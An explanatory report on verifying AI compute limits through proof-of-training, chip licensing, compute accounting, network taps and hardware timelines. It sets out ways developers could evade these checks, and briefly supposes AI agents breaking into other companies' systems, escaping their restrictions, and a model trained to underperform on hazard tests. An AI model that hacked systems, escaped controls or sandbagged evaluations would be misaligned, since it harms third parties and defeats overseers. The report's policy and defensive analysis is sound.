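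There is decent reason to expect that cryptographic proofs can cover training, since the backward pass consists mostly of the same operations as the forward pass, with the matrices transposed. The details of the chips could cause more trouble. The proof has to reproduce the GPU's rounding and order of addition exactly, or honest developers will fail the check, and someone currently has to work out the equations for each type of chip by hand. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent calculation errors in a training run the size of Llama's, and nobody can yet reliably tell these errors from deliberate changes.

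The designers' target is a language model with at least a million parameters and gradients (the calculated changes to the weights) that match the GPU's bit for bit. A million-parameter model would be about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Success would show that the method works, but not how much a frontier-scale proof would cost. The designers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take 36 months, but this depends on progress with several other problems.

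The design also covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many frontier models send each token to a few specialised groups of weights, and the choice of group would need its own proof. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning either. The designers describe support for both as an addition to the basic protocol, which may be true, but until someone builds it, a developer could do a lot of training that the proofs don't cover.

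### Proving how well the finished model performs

Liang and colleagues avoid backpropagation. Their system is called a proof of training, but it proves how a finished model performs on a test. The auditor first chooses what to measure, such as the average error in predicting the next token. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the developer runs the model on the texts and proves the score without revealing the weights.

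For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for a text of 512 tokens. At 13 billion parameters it takes 131 seconds. The auditor can check any of these proofs in under half a second. But these figures cover only the main operations. Liang and colleagues timed each operation separately on synthetic numbers, estimated some of the larger cases from smaller ones, and added up the times. They haven't reported the time for one complete proof of a real model.

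Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and, if the measured rate holds, about half an hour for a model with 13 billion parameters. The developer does this once per model, but each test also requires commitments to the intermediate results. Excluding those further commitments, testing a 13-billion-parameter model on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens would take one A100 about 36 hours, which a regulator could reasonably ask for.

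Liang and colleagues compare these times with Kaizen's 15 minutes for a far smaller network. The comparison isn't very informative, because Kaizen proves an iteration of training, while their system proves a single forward pass. Their proof doesn't need more computation when the training run is longer, because it contains nothing about the run.

For the same reason, it can't show how much compute the developer used. Suppose the legal limit is 10^26 FLOP, and two companies produce equally good models. One used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, while the other was less efficient and used 3 × 10^26. Both can prove the same score, so the auditor can't tell from the proofs which company broke the law.

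A cryptographic proof also cannot show that the developer left out forbidden data. An auditor who already has a banned document can sometimes find evidence that the developer used it, because an unusually low error on a text suggests that the model was trained on it. An ordinary error proves very little, because memorisation fades and the model may have learned the same facts from a different document.

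A proof of performance is more useful when the rule concerns what a model can do. After an incident in which an AI agent broke into other companies' systems, a government might care more about a model's hacking ability than about how many FLOP went into training it. A high score on a hacking test would be good evidence that the committed model is dangerous, but a low score would be weaker evidence that it is safe. Better prompts or extra tools might raise a low score, and the developer could have trained the model to do badly on that kind of test.

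The company might also commit to a weak model and deploy a stronger one. To rule this out, it would have to prove, at least now and then, that its public service uses the committed weights. Xia and colleagues describe how a provider could still produce a valid proof while keeping a large model's architecture but choosing weights that make it behave like a much smaller one. The proof shows only that the provider followed the declared calculation, not that the calculation needed a large model.

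With ZkAudit, a developer commits to a dataset and a model's weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Auditors can then request any calculation on the hidden data or weights, such as a search for banned material, and receive a proof of the answer. This is close to what a regulator would want, but ZkAudit takes 328 seconds per training iteration for an image model with only 3.5 million parameters.

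Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also allow claims about the data, such as that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of it. To reduce computation, they would run the classifier on a random sample. Sampling works well for testing a claim about the whole dataset, but it is likely to miss a few forbidden documents. If a developer hid 1,000 of them among a billion, a sample of 100,000 would have about a 10% chance of including any.

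## What do these tools miss, and can each cover the other's gaps?

A developer can prove that one training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP while secretly training a second model. Replay and zero-knowledge proofs both start from a record that the developer supplies, so they can test only the runs that the developer declares. Chip licences limit everything a chip does, reported or not, but the authority can't see what the chip did. Shavit's snapshots of chip memory come closest to covering both gaps, since the owner must explain any snapshot an inspector finds, but every chip would need the snapshot firmware.

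Baker and colleagues distinguish four ways to cheat. An owner can describe a run falsely, or describe it truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule. It can also do unreported work in a known data centre, or use a data centre that nobody knows about. Proof-of-training helps with false or rule-breaking declarations but not with unreported work. A sensible cheat will choose the method least likely to be noticed, so better proofs achieve little if nobody looks for hidden runs. An owner could also combine two small violations, such as using spare hours in a known data centre and running a modest hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

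### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting addresses unreported work in known data centres. The owner has to account for nearly all the computing its chips could have done, leaving too little unexplained for a large hidden run, so the verifier doesn't have to find the run itself. In the version that Petrie and colleagues describe, a developer verifies all its workloads and shows that their FLOP add up to the total capacity of its data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make the same argument using chip-hours, where the owner shows that too few unverified hours remain for a violation.

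Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and can explain 95% of their hours over six months. The other 5% is equal to 5,000 chips working full time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could use to add up each customer's computing:

compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Assume a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, which gives the same working speed as in the earlier examples:

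10^15 × 0.4 × (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) × 5,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is only a third of a 10^26 limit, but it is enough for a large model. It comes to about 912,000 chip-days, slightly more than Meta's 16,000 H100s supplied during 54 days of Llama 3 training. The company could also spread the missing hours across the whole fleet, rather than take them from 5,000 particular chips, by training for 72 minutes a day, saving the weights and continuing the next day.

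How much unexplained time a verifier can accept depends on the size of the fleet:

| Share of hours unexplained | Hidden compute in six months, 100,000 chips | Hidden compute in six months, 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5% | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 20% | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

An absolute limit on unexplained chip-hours therefore makes more sense than a fixed percentage for everyone. It should cover all of an owner's sites and rented machines together. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that cloud providers would probably have to share information, because a customer could otherwise spread its work among several of them.

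### Why 95% is hard to reach

The verifier can count the hours a chip was switched on much more easily than the operations it performed. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. One of their methods assumes that the declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)

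Suppose the verifier assumes that training uses 50% of the chips' peak performance, a rate reportedly already common. If an honest developer manages only 40%, its declared work explains 80% of its chip-hours, and it comes under suspicion for the other 20%. If the verifier instead assumes 40% and the developer secretly reaches 50%, the developer can finish its declared work in 80% of the time and use the rest for undeclared work, while appearing to have accounted for every hour. On 100,000 chips over six months, the hidden 20% is worth about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds a limit of 10^26.

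This looks like the weakest part of the method. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume a high but achievable level of efficiency and give honest developers technical help to reach it. The verifier might charge for this help, since greater efficiency would lower the developer's power bills.

Facility power records offer limited help. A meter on each server's power supply shows when the chips were working, and inspectors can compare the pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared work. Estimating the number of operations from power use is harder, because the relationship depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the age of the hardware. Developers also repeat some calculations during training to save memory, and a cheat could pass off other work as this repetition.

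Scher and Thiergart favour a method that avoids most of these estimates. Engineers would group chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow connection to everything else. Text can pass through the slow connection, but the much larger updates that chips exchange during training can't pass quickly enough for a pod to usefully join a big training run, however efficient its software. The method works on existing chips and needs inspectors, cameras and modified networking equipment, but no access to the developer's code. However, the limit might also block services that handle images or video, and training methods that need less communication would weaken it.

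Shavit's exemption for chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, may be unnecessary. The owner could move that work to ordinary processors, or the two sides could agree on a separate test for the software.

### Six ways to look for unreported work

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. In principle, a full version of any layer could verify compliance alone, and several together would cover one another's failures.

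| Layer | What the verifier does | Does it need new AI chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Collects signed records of what each chip ran | Probably, since current features look hackable | Rival states may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Compares traffic between machines with the declared work | No, but the most thorough taps need redesigned networking hardware | Taps placed further from the chips see less of the traffic |
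| Power meters and other sensors | Compares physical measurements with the declared work | No | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Gives staff a safe way to report violations | No | A small, loyal group may keep a secret |
| Interviews | Questions staff about the declared work | No | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Looks for violations without the owner's help | No | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

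The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Taps and sensors also work with existing AI chips, but someone has to make and install them, and the analysis isn't finished.

Accounting also needs a reliable total. Scher and Thiergart would have owners register every chip and its location, with inspectors checking random samples and cameras watching for removals. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because better methods of distributed training let many small sites do the work of one large one. New chips come from fewer than 20 factories, which makes them fairly easy to register. Millions of older ones are already in use, and nobody seems to have kept a central record of them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that smuggled chips leave few formal records, and that states may refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military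 data centres. (Chips made outside the scheme are a separate problem, which depends on who joins it.)

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of MIRI explains how a network tap could work without exposing secrets. A piece of glass splits the light in a fibre-optic cable, and a simple device hashes the copied traffic. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The owner keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and has to supply any pieces the verifier later picks. Guarded machines inside the data centre then repeat the computation that supposedly produced those pieces. If 3,000 random checks find no mismatch, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false.

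A tap can't record work that never sends anything across it. For running models, the tapped boundary can enclose just a few hundred chips. Training needs a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on far faster cables. Cankaya also proposes filling a machine's memory with random data and then requesting random pieces of it at short notice. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it had no room for a hidden model at that moment. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives hours, so a verifier couldn't do this constantly. The draft only briefly outlines how to compare all this evidence with the hardware's total capacity.

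The many people who work on a large AI model may notice violations that the equipment misses. Baker and colleagues report that the published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. They suggest that all relevant employees take turns spending the same amount of time in an office controlled by the verifier, so that anyone who reports a violation doesn't stand out. While there, employees could also review the declarations about their own work, because an engineer unaware of a secret run might still notice that the official description of a cluster is wrong. This protection would weaken if AI systems took over more of the engineering and fewer people had to know about a secret run.

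### Renewing licences only after an audit

Licences and proofs can be joined by making each renewal depend on an account of the previous period. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a regulator renew a chip's licence if, for instance, snapshots of its memory match the registered work. Baker and colleagues propose chips that slow themselves down unless the verifier regularly signs a confirmation, based on certificates of what they ran. Put together with compute accounting, the cycle could work like this:

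1. The authority issues licences for a fixed period, which sets the maximum number of chip-hours.
2. The developer commits to records of its work as it goes, while taps and meters collect separate evidence.
3. At the end of the period, the developer declares how it used the hours. The verifier checks a random sample by replay or zero-knowledge proof, and adds up the total.
4. If the unexplained remainder is small enough, the authority signs the next licences. If it isn't, the authority asks for more evidence, issues shorter licences or refuses.

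Licences put a firm upper limit on the hours that licensed chips can have worked, and proof-of-training shows the authority what those hours were used for. If licence renewal depends on accounting for past hours, the authority can refuse to renew when, say, 20% of them are unexplained. Without that link, a verifier could only report the gap to someone with the power to act. A hidden data centre would also run out of licensed hours if its chips had working licence checks, because its owner couldn't account for the chips without revealing them.

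The delay sets a limit on what this can prevent. Suppose licences last a week, and each audit takes another week while the chips run on the next licence. A company that put all 100,000 chips into a forbidden run could do two weeks of work before a refusal took effect:

10^5 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 1.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about half of a 10^26 limit, so the scheme would stop this run in time. A million chips would reach the limit in under three days. For fleets that large, the authority would need very short licences or a continuous check, such as pods with slow outside connections. The company would also keep the unfinished weights and could continue training them on any chips it had freed from the lock.

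Automatically refusing licences would be dangerous because chips miscalculate and records go missing, so honest accounts will sometimes fail. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but if it excused them all, a cheat could pass off violations as faults. Baker and colleagues would increase the pressure gradually, from requests for clarification to focused investigations and, if necessary, temporary pauses. Licences of different lengths suit that approach well. If the verifier needs to see licences but not refuse them, Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip owner sign its own licences on a few monitored machines.

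All of this is still a proposal. Neither Scher and Thiergart nor Baker and colleagues describe a working system that ties licence renewal to verified computation, and no such system appears to be in operation.

### When compute is the wrong thing to count

Even if a system combining chip licensing and proof-of-training counted every operation correctly, it would still only limit compute, and the capability developers can get from a given amount of compute keeps changing.

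**Better algorithms.** Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today needs about 96,000 chip-months at the speed assumed above. After two years, an equally capable model would need about 10,700 chip-months at the slow rate and only 27 at the fast one. That range is too wide to plan with, but even the slow rate is a problem. The 5,000 unexplained chips in the first example could do 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, which after one year of threefold progress would be almost as useful as 10^26 is now. Licences and proofs would still enforce the old compute threshold, so somebody has to keep lowering it. Barnett would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. He accepts that governing compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were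 enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Baker and colleagues also doubt that verification can hold back a particular capability forever. They see its role as watching the frontier, so that others have time to prepare defences.

**Distillation and fine-tuning.** Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and can produce similar abilities with much less compute. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP to pre-train, that is under 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips could do in a month. Chip licensing would therefore do little to limit either method unless it covered very small clusters. Proof-of-training can help if the rule also counts the compute used to train the original model and the developer discloses where its data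 came from. Neither tool would do much about a small, undeclared job using a copied model.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so they need less compute than their size suggests. At six FLOP per active weight for each token, a model with 10^12 weights that uses 5 × 10^10 of them at a time would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10^13 tokens, a twentieth of what a dense model of the same size would need. Licences still limit the total hours chips can run. Proofs of training still work in principle, but Baker and colleagues point out that the choice of weights can depend on which other inputs the model processes at the same time, so a verifier may have to repeat whole batches.

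**Reinforcement learning after pre-training.** Licences can restrict this stage as long as they cover every use of the chip. Proof-of-training is less able to cover it, for the reasons given earlier. A rule that restricts training but exempts inference would probably leave a large gap, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, with a model generating text. A developer could have the model generate its attempts in pods meant for customers and send only the text to a small training cluster, but it would then have to send the updated weights back. At an assumed 100 megabits per second, sending an 810-gigabyte model to each pod would take 18 hours, which is a real obstacle. A developer that trained only a small set of added weights would avoid most of that delay.

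Chip licences work best when training is spread over many sites, because they apply to a chip wherever it is and the authority can add up the hours across sites. The authority can learn little about other sites from one site's proof unless all of them keep accounts. The main gap is the exemption for small clusters, which most schemes include to spare universities and small firms. Scher and Thiergart think even sites with hundreds or low thousands of chips may be difficult to exempt. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters or, failing that, asking internet providers to look for unusual transfers between them. He expects that skilled adversaries could disguise these transfers.

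A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation when answering, either by generating more text first or by trying several answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* calls this a separate loophole in training limits, because the added capability takes no further training compute. Proof-of-training doesn't limit this computation, and a licence does so only if it covers inference as well as training. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results take a great deal of computing, they may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already monitor. But a model that needed 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, and a group that small would fall below almost any threshold for licensing or accounting.

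## How mature are these tools, and when could they be in use?

Nobody has yet used chip licensing or proof-of-training to govern AI. Parts of both exist, some on chips already in data centres. Published estimates of the time needed to finish the rest range from three months to ten years, mostly because they use different definitions of "finished".

### Twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveys the literature from 2022 to 2026 and rates twenty mechanisms on an adapted scale of technology readiness levels (TRL). Engineers use TRL to track an invention from an idea at level 1 to routine use at level 9.

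| Rating | TRL | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, attestation built on commercial products |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip FLOP metering, proof-of-training, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches |
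| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

Some mechanisms have two ratings because they come in easier and harder versions. For example, software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari rates it as deployable for cooperative cloud providers but only near-term against owners who disguise their work, because nobody has systematically tested it against disguised work.

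The deployable mechanisms mostly observe data centres from outside or rely on administrative rules, while those a treaty between rivals would need most still require R&D. This pattern seems right, but a single maturity rating for each mechanism is too coarse for chip licensing and proof-of-training.

Proof-of-training by replay already has working prototypes, from Xia and colleagues and from Gensyn. It looks closer to near-term if the developer cooperates and trusts the auditor. Nobody has prototyped a zero-knowledge proof of a frontier training run, so "requires R&D" fits that version well.

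Licensing has the same problem. The rating for hardware off-switches fits Petrie's security blocks, but his firmware design has no separate rating. That design uses security features that some chips already have, and Ansari rates attestation built on those features as near-term. A government that wants licences only for companies under its own laws is therefore probably closer to having them than the off-switch rating suggests.

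### What current chips already provide

The H100 is the best-documented example. It has the firmware checks and rollback protection that Petrie's firmware licences need and, according to its product brief, can also cancel signing keys that are no longer safe. For attestation, the GPU signs a report, and a protected area of the server's main processor checks it.

An H100 also has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. RAND suggested adding logic that compares these counters with a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip but also the weakest against cheating, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. On-chip metering still lacks a count that outsiders can trust.

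A licence check could run on processors already built into Nvidia's GPUs. Petrie and Aarne report that each GPU contains between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processor cores, some of which form a management processor that can reach everything on the GPU, including its memory controllers. A firmware update could give these cores new functions, but only the manufacturer can sign it. Petrie and Aarne also describe a common attack on signature checks, in which someone briefly disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of verification. Without protection against this, the chip can accept altered firmware.

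CNAS found similar mechanisms in many ordinary products. The iPhone uses one to block unauthorised apps, Google uses one to check remotely that its data-centre chips haven't been compromised, and some video games use one to catch cheats. The iPhone is the most relevant example because it enforces a rule against its own user. But bypassing the iPhone's app block doesn't give anyone a frontier AI model, so the iPhone's success is little evidence of how hard a chip owner would try to bypass a similar mechanism.

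Confidential computing uses trusted execution environments to shield code and data. It can also produce signed evidence of which software is running, and a verifier would use this evidence. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that confidential computing didn't yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, which would rule out using it for any frontier training run.

That statement is based on an April 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues, which added that Nvidia had suggested its next generation of chips would have this support. That same month, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's early version as limited to a single server. Nvidia has since released newer chips, so the limit may no longer apply. A regulator would have to check this for each type of chip.

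Some kinds of proof-of-training would need more than support for many GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would like the GPUs to hash the traffic inside each server, which a device on the external cables can't monitor. They write that, as of June 2026, Nvidia's confidential computing had neither the interface nor the speed for this.

Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have started to build training records on these features. The server's processors sign a record of the software they load and of the data and code used in training, and an auditor with the full logs can check what ran. This kind of record is fairly quick to introduce, but a sophisticated owner with physical access could probably defeat it.

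### Prototypes and test beds

FlexHEG is the most ambitious hardware design and the least developed. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. That is a useful component, but far from a guarantee processor that reads all the chip's data inside a sealed enclosure. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described FlexHEG devices as conceptual, and nobody seems to have shown a complete one since.

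Two newer projects test verification on racks of AI servers. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo written after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, describes both. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200s, the successor to the H100. The pilot copies network traffic with taps and checks it by recomputation. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to wipe a machine's memory, all of which a verifier would need to look for hidden work.

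The other project belongs to Lucid Computing, a startup that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes what it finds, including failures. This is much better than letting a company choose its own tests.

Amodo's post reports no results from either project, and none seem to be public yet. The most useful result would probably be the cost of beating a mechanism on the hundredth server, after the red team has learned how to beat it on the first. The false-alarm rate on ordinary workloads would also be valuable, because an authority that ties licences to audits needs to know how often honest owners will fail them.

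Proof-of-training has more published measurements, but all of them come from models and runs far below frontier scale, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't yet built the prover for their scheme.

Amodo also notes that engineers need to know which claims governments want to verify. Some tools support several claims, while others support only one, for example that a cluster is running existing models rather than training new ones. If governments wait until after an incident to choose their rules, part of the engineering will be delayed too.

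### What the estimates count as finished

| Source and date | What would exist at the end | Time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie, 2024 | Proof of concept for firmware licences | 3 months | Rough guess, without access to the chips' internal designs |
| Petrie, 2024 | Firmware licences on new and existing chips | 12 months at best | The chips have the needed features, and the manufacturer signs the update |
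| CNAS, January 2024 | Security features strong enough for hostile settings | 18 months to 4 years | Serious effort by leading chip firms; development only |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres | 1 to 3 years | Mostly proven techniques |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | FlexHEG by firmware update or added parts | 2 to 4 years | Easy to integrate with current hardware |
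| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | Chips with built-in FlexHEG displace older ones in frontier development | 3.7 to 7.9 years | The manufacturer is actively working on it, and compute keeps growing as fast as before |
| Petrie and colleagues, April 2025 | Very strong physical security and sophisticated verification | "Several years" | None stated in detail |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, June 2026 | Deployable proof of concept for zero-knowledge verification | About 36 months | Coordinated progress on thirteen open problems; pre-training of dense models only |
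| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, June 2026 | Special verification chips in use across whole clusters | 6 to 10 years | Includes design, manufacture and certification |

CNAS's estimate covers only the time until the technology is ready, before customers have bought any of the new chips. Ansari, citing the same CNAS report, adds four years for the chips to be deployed widely enough, which makes 5.5 to 8 years in total. Petrie and Aarne's range of 3.7 to 7.9 years includes deployment, with 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones.

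Counted this way, the estimates for new hardware are much closer together, and all three allow for something between 6 and about 8 years. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the FlexHEG reports. None of the estimates comes from a chip manufacturer. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, and Petrie and Aarne found only informal claims that a major change takes about three years.

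Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare 36 months for their own design with 6 to 10 years for special chips, but the first figure covers only a proof of concept, while the second includes certification and installation across clusters. The most secure form of their design also needs some new hardware, because the auditor's network device would have to hash at least 400 gigabits a second. They list an open design for such a device among thirteen unsolved problems.

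The 36 months depend mainly on three of those problems. The first is to make the backward pass of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, exactly repeatable without slowing it much. Current methods slow it by 23 to 82%, and the target is under 5%. The second is to work out which bytes on a cable belong to which intermediate result. The third is the zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, which could turn out to be impossible in this form. If everything goes well, the proof of concept would arrive in mid-2029. It seems safer for a government to treat that date as a research target than to plan around it.

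Petrie's best-case estimate of 12 months is the shortest for licences on real chips. One argument for it is that Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021, and Petrie thinks a simple licence would probably be easier than that because the chip doesn't have to work out what kind of job it is running. His robust version would take about six months to develop, which leaves time to test and distribute it. However, the 12 months start only when a manufacturer begins work, and more than two years after his paper, none seems to have announced even the proof of concept.

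Much of the remaining difference comes from how strong an opponent each estimate assumes. Petrie accepts that a firmware licence will be open to physical attack, whereas the FlexHEG report's "several years" refers to enclosures that could resist a state. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early systems could make do with locks, seals, sensors and cameras. If the sensors detected an intruder, the machine would wipe its memory, and perhaps also the code it needs to start. An owner with time and a laboratory could probably defeat these protections, but they might be enough for companies that inspectors visit.

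If work on everything began in January 2027, firmware licences could be available no earlier than the end of that year. Tamper-evident enclosures would follow between 2028 and 2030, and a FlexHEG made from added parts between 2029 and 2031. Chips with built-in FlexHEG would come to dominate frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because data centres built before 2030 may still be in use when much more powerful AI arrives, but that goal now looks unachievable.

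### How fast would new chips replace the old ones?

When any scheme that needs new hardware begins, many existing chips will lack that hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant share of the world's compute will remain outside any hardware scheme during the transition to new chips. That share is easy to estimate.

Let the total computing capacity of all AI chips be C on the day when every new chip becomes licensable, and suppose it grows g-fold a year. After t years, the total is C × g^t. If owners keep all their old chips, C of this still can't be licensed, so:

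licensable share = 1 − C ÷ (C × g^t) = 1 − g^(−t)

The research institute Epoch AI, which Petrie and Aarne cite, found that the installed computing power of Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months. This gives g = 2^(12/10), or about 2.3. The figure dates from early 2025 or earlier and covers only Nvidia, so the table also shows a slower case. The last column assumes that each chip works for exactly five years and that past growth was also 2.3-fold a year.

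| Years after every new chip is licensable | Licensable share if capacity grows 2.3-fold a year | Licensable share if it grows 1.5-fold | Old capacity still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 33% | 98% |
| 2 | 81% | 56% | 93% |
| 3 | 92% | 70% | 82% |
| 4 | 96% | 80% | 57% |
| 5 | 98% | 87% | None |

The faster case fits Petrie and Aarne's estimate well. After their 2.7 to 3.9 years, between 89% and 96% of capacity would be licensable.

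The last column is more worrying because most of the old chips are still running, even though their share of the total falls quickly as new ones arrive. Growth is so fast that more than half of the old capacity is under a year old when the change comes, and 82% of the old capacity still works three years later. Chips may also stay in use for longer than the assumed five years, because owners would have a reason to keep chips that nobody can switch off. Such chips might even sell at a premium.

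If governments responded to an incident by cutting the supply of new AI chips, g would fall towards 1 and licensable chips would take much longer to make up most of the total. The absolute amount of unlicensable compute wouldn't grow, though, and that matters more to anyone worried about a secret training run.

The development period matters even more. While engineers work on the new design, factories keep producing chips without it. At the same growth rate, the unlicensable stock would multiply during development by:

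2^(18/10) ≈ 3.5 over 18 months

2^(48/10) ≈ 28 over four years

These are the two ends of CNAS's range. Every ten months of delay doubles the computing power that will stay outside the scheme until the chips wear out.

Firmware licences are the only version of chip licensing that could cover chips already sold. Petrie found public evidence that the H100 has the necessary features, but some older chips may lack them. Even a firmware licence that a determined attacker could break would cover many chips that built-in security can't reach for years.

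### What the old stock could train

The unlicensable chips would be much less worrying if they couldn't be used on their own to train a dangerous model. Nobody has a reliable count of them, so it is easier to estimate how many one owner would need for a training run. A useful comparison from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s. The largest run in this table is the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra given at the start, and every chip is treated as an H100 performing 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

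| Old chips in one run | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 67 days | 6 months | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 11 days | 29 days | 12 months |
| 1 million | 26 hours | 3 days | 38 days |

The calculation leaves out the difficulty of linking the chips, which would be severe for a million chips in different countries. But the cluster that trained Astra had about 100,000 chips, and an owner with that many already in one place wouldn't need to link anything new.

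The times in this table stay the same as licensable chips take over the market. Four years into the transition, 96% of the world's capacity might be licensable, but an owner with 100,000 working H100s could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. Petrie and Aarne treat old chips as displaced once they are no longer useful for frontier development. This makes sense if the danger comes from whoever has the most advanced model. If it comes from any model above a fixed level of ability, old chips become more useful for training one as algorithms improve. At the slower of the rates that Barnett cites, threefold a year, a given amount of compute would achieve as much after four years as 3^4 = 81 times that amount does now. In that case, a verifier would have to find the old chips and watch them, or their owners would have to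 give them up.

### What money and emergency powers could shorten

Money could probably speed up the early engineering. Petrie and Aarne think a major outside effort costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working FlexHEG compatible with leading chips. They divide the effort into four projects: the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of computations and the automatic checks. Their estimates add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of integrating the four projects.

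That is at most about the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B. A government alarmed by an incident could fund all four projects at once and pay for alternative designs in case the first fails. The projects partly depend on one another, but many parts can proceed in parallel. For example, engineers can develop the record of computations on ordinary programmable network cards before a secure guarantee processor exists.

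Legal powers might save more time than extra funding would. Outside engineers don't know how much secure memory a chip has left or exactly how its internal processors work, and they can't sign firmware. An order requiring manufacturers to share this information and build the update themselves would remove much of the guesswork from Petrie's estimate. Such an order could also help with proof-of-training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list three ways to match network traffic to training data, and only one, a special mode supplied by the chip vendor, wouldn't require an outside team to keep maintaining its own software.

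Governments could also compel owners to install the update. Where the law doesn't allow this, Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases. Distributing the update could then take months, when it might otherwise take years, at least among owners who obey the law.

AI systems may also shorten some of the software work. Petrie and colleagues imagine a government using them to write new verification programs after an incident, and using at least as much computing power to run other AI systems that check the results. The 2024 and 2025 estimates could therefore be too long for software. However, if the incident involved AI agents escaping their restrictions, people might reasonably hesitate to let similar agents write the code that restricts chips.

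Testing is harder to shorten because a rushed release can do lasting damage. Petrie warns that chip owners can keep running a flawed firmware version that the manufacturer has signed, even after it releases a fix. CNAS recommends public prizes for finding such flaws in existing chips. People can start looking for them before any licensing firmware exists, so offering prizes now would save time later.

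Extra spending would do little to shorten the manufacturing cycle, which Petrie and Aarne say lasts several years. A new design has to go through engineering, production and testing, and a mistake in the circuits means making new chips. Research is also hard to schedule. Ten teams would probably find out sooner than one whether the proof of backpropagation works, but they might find that it doesn't.

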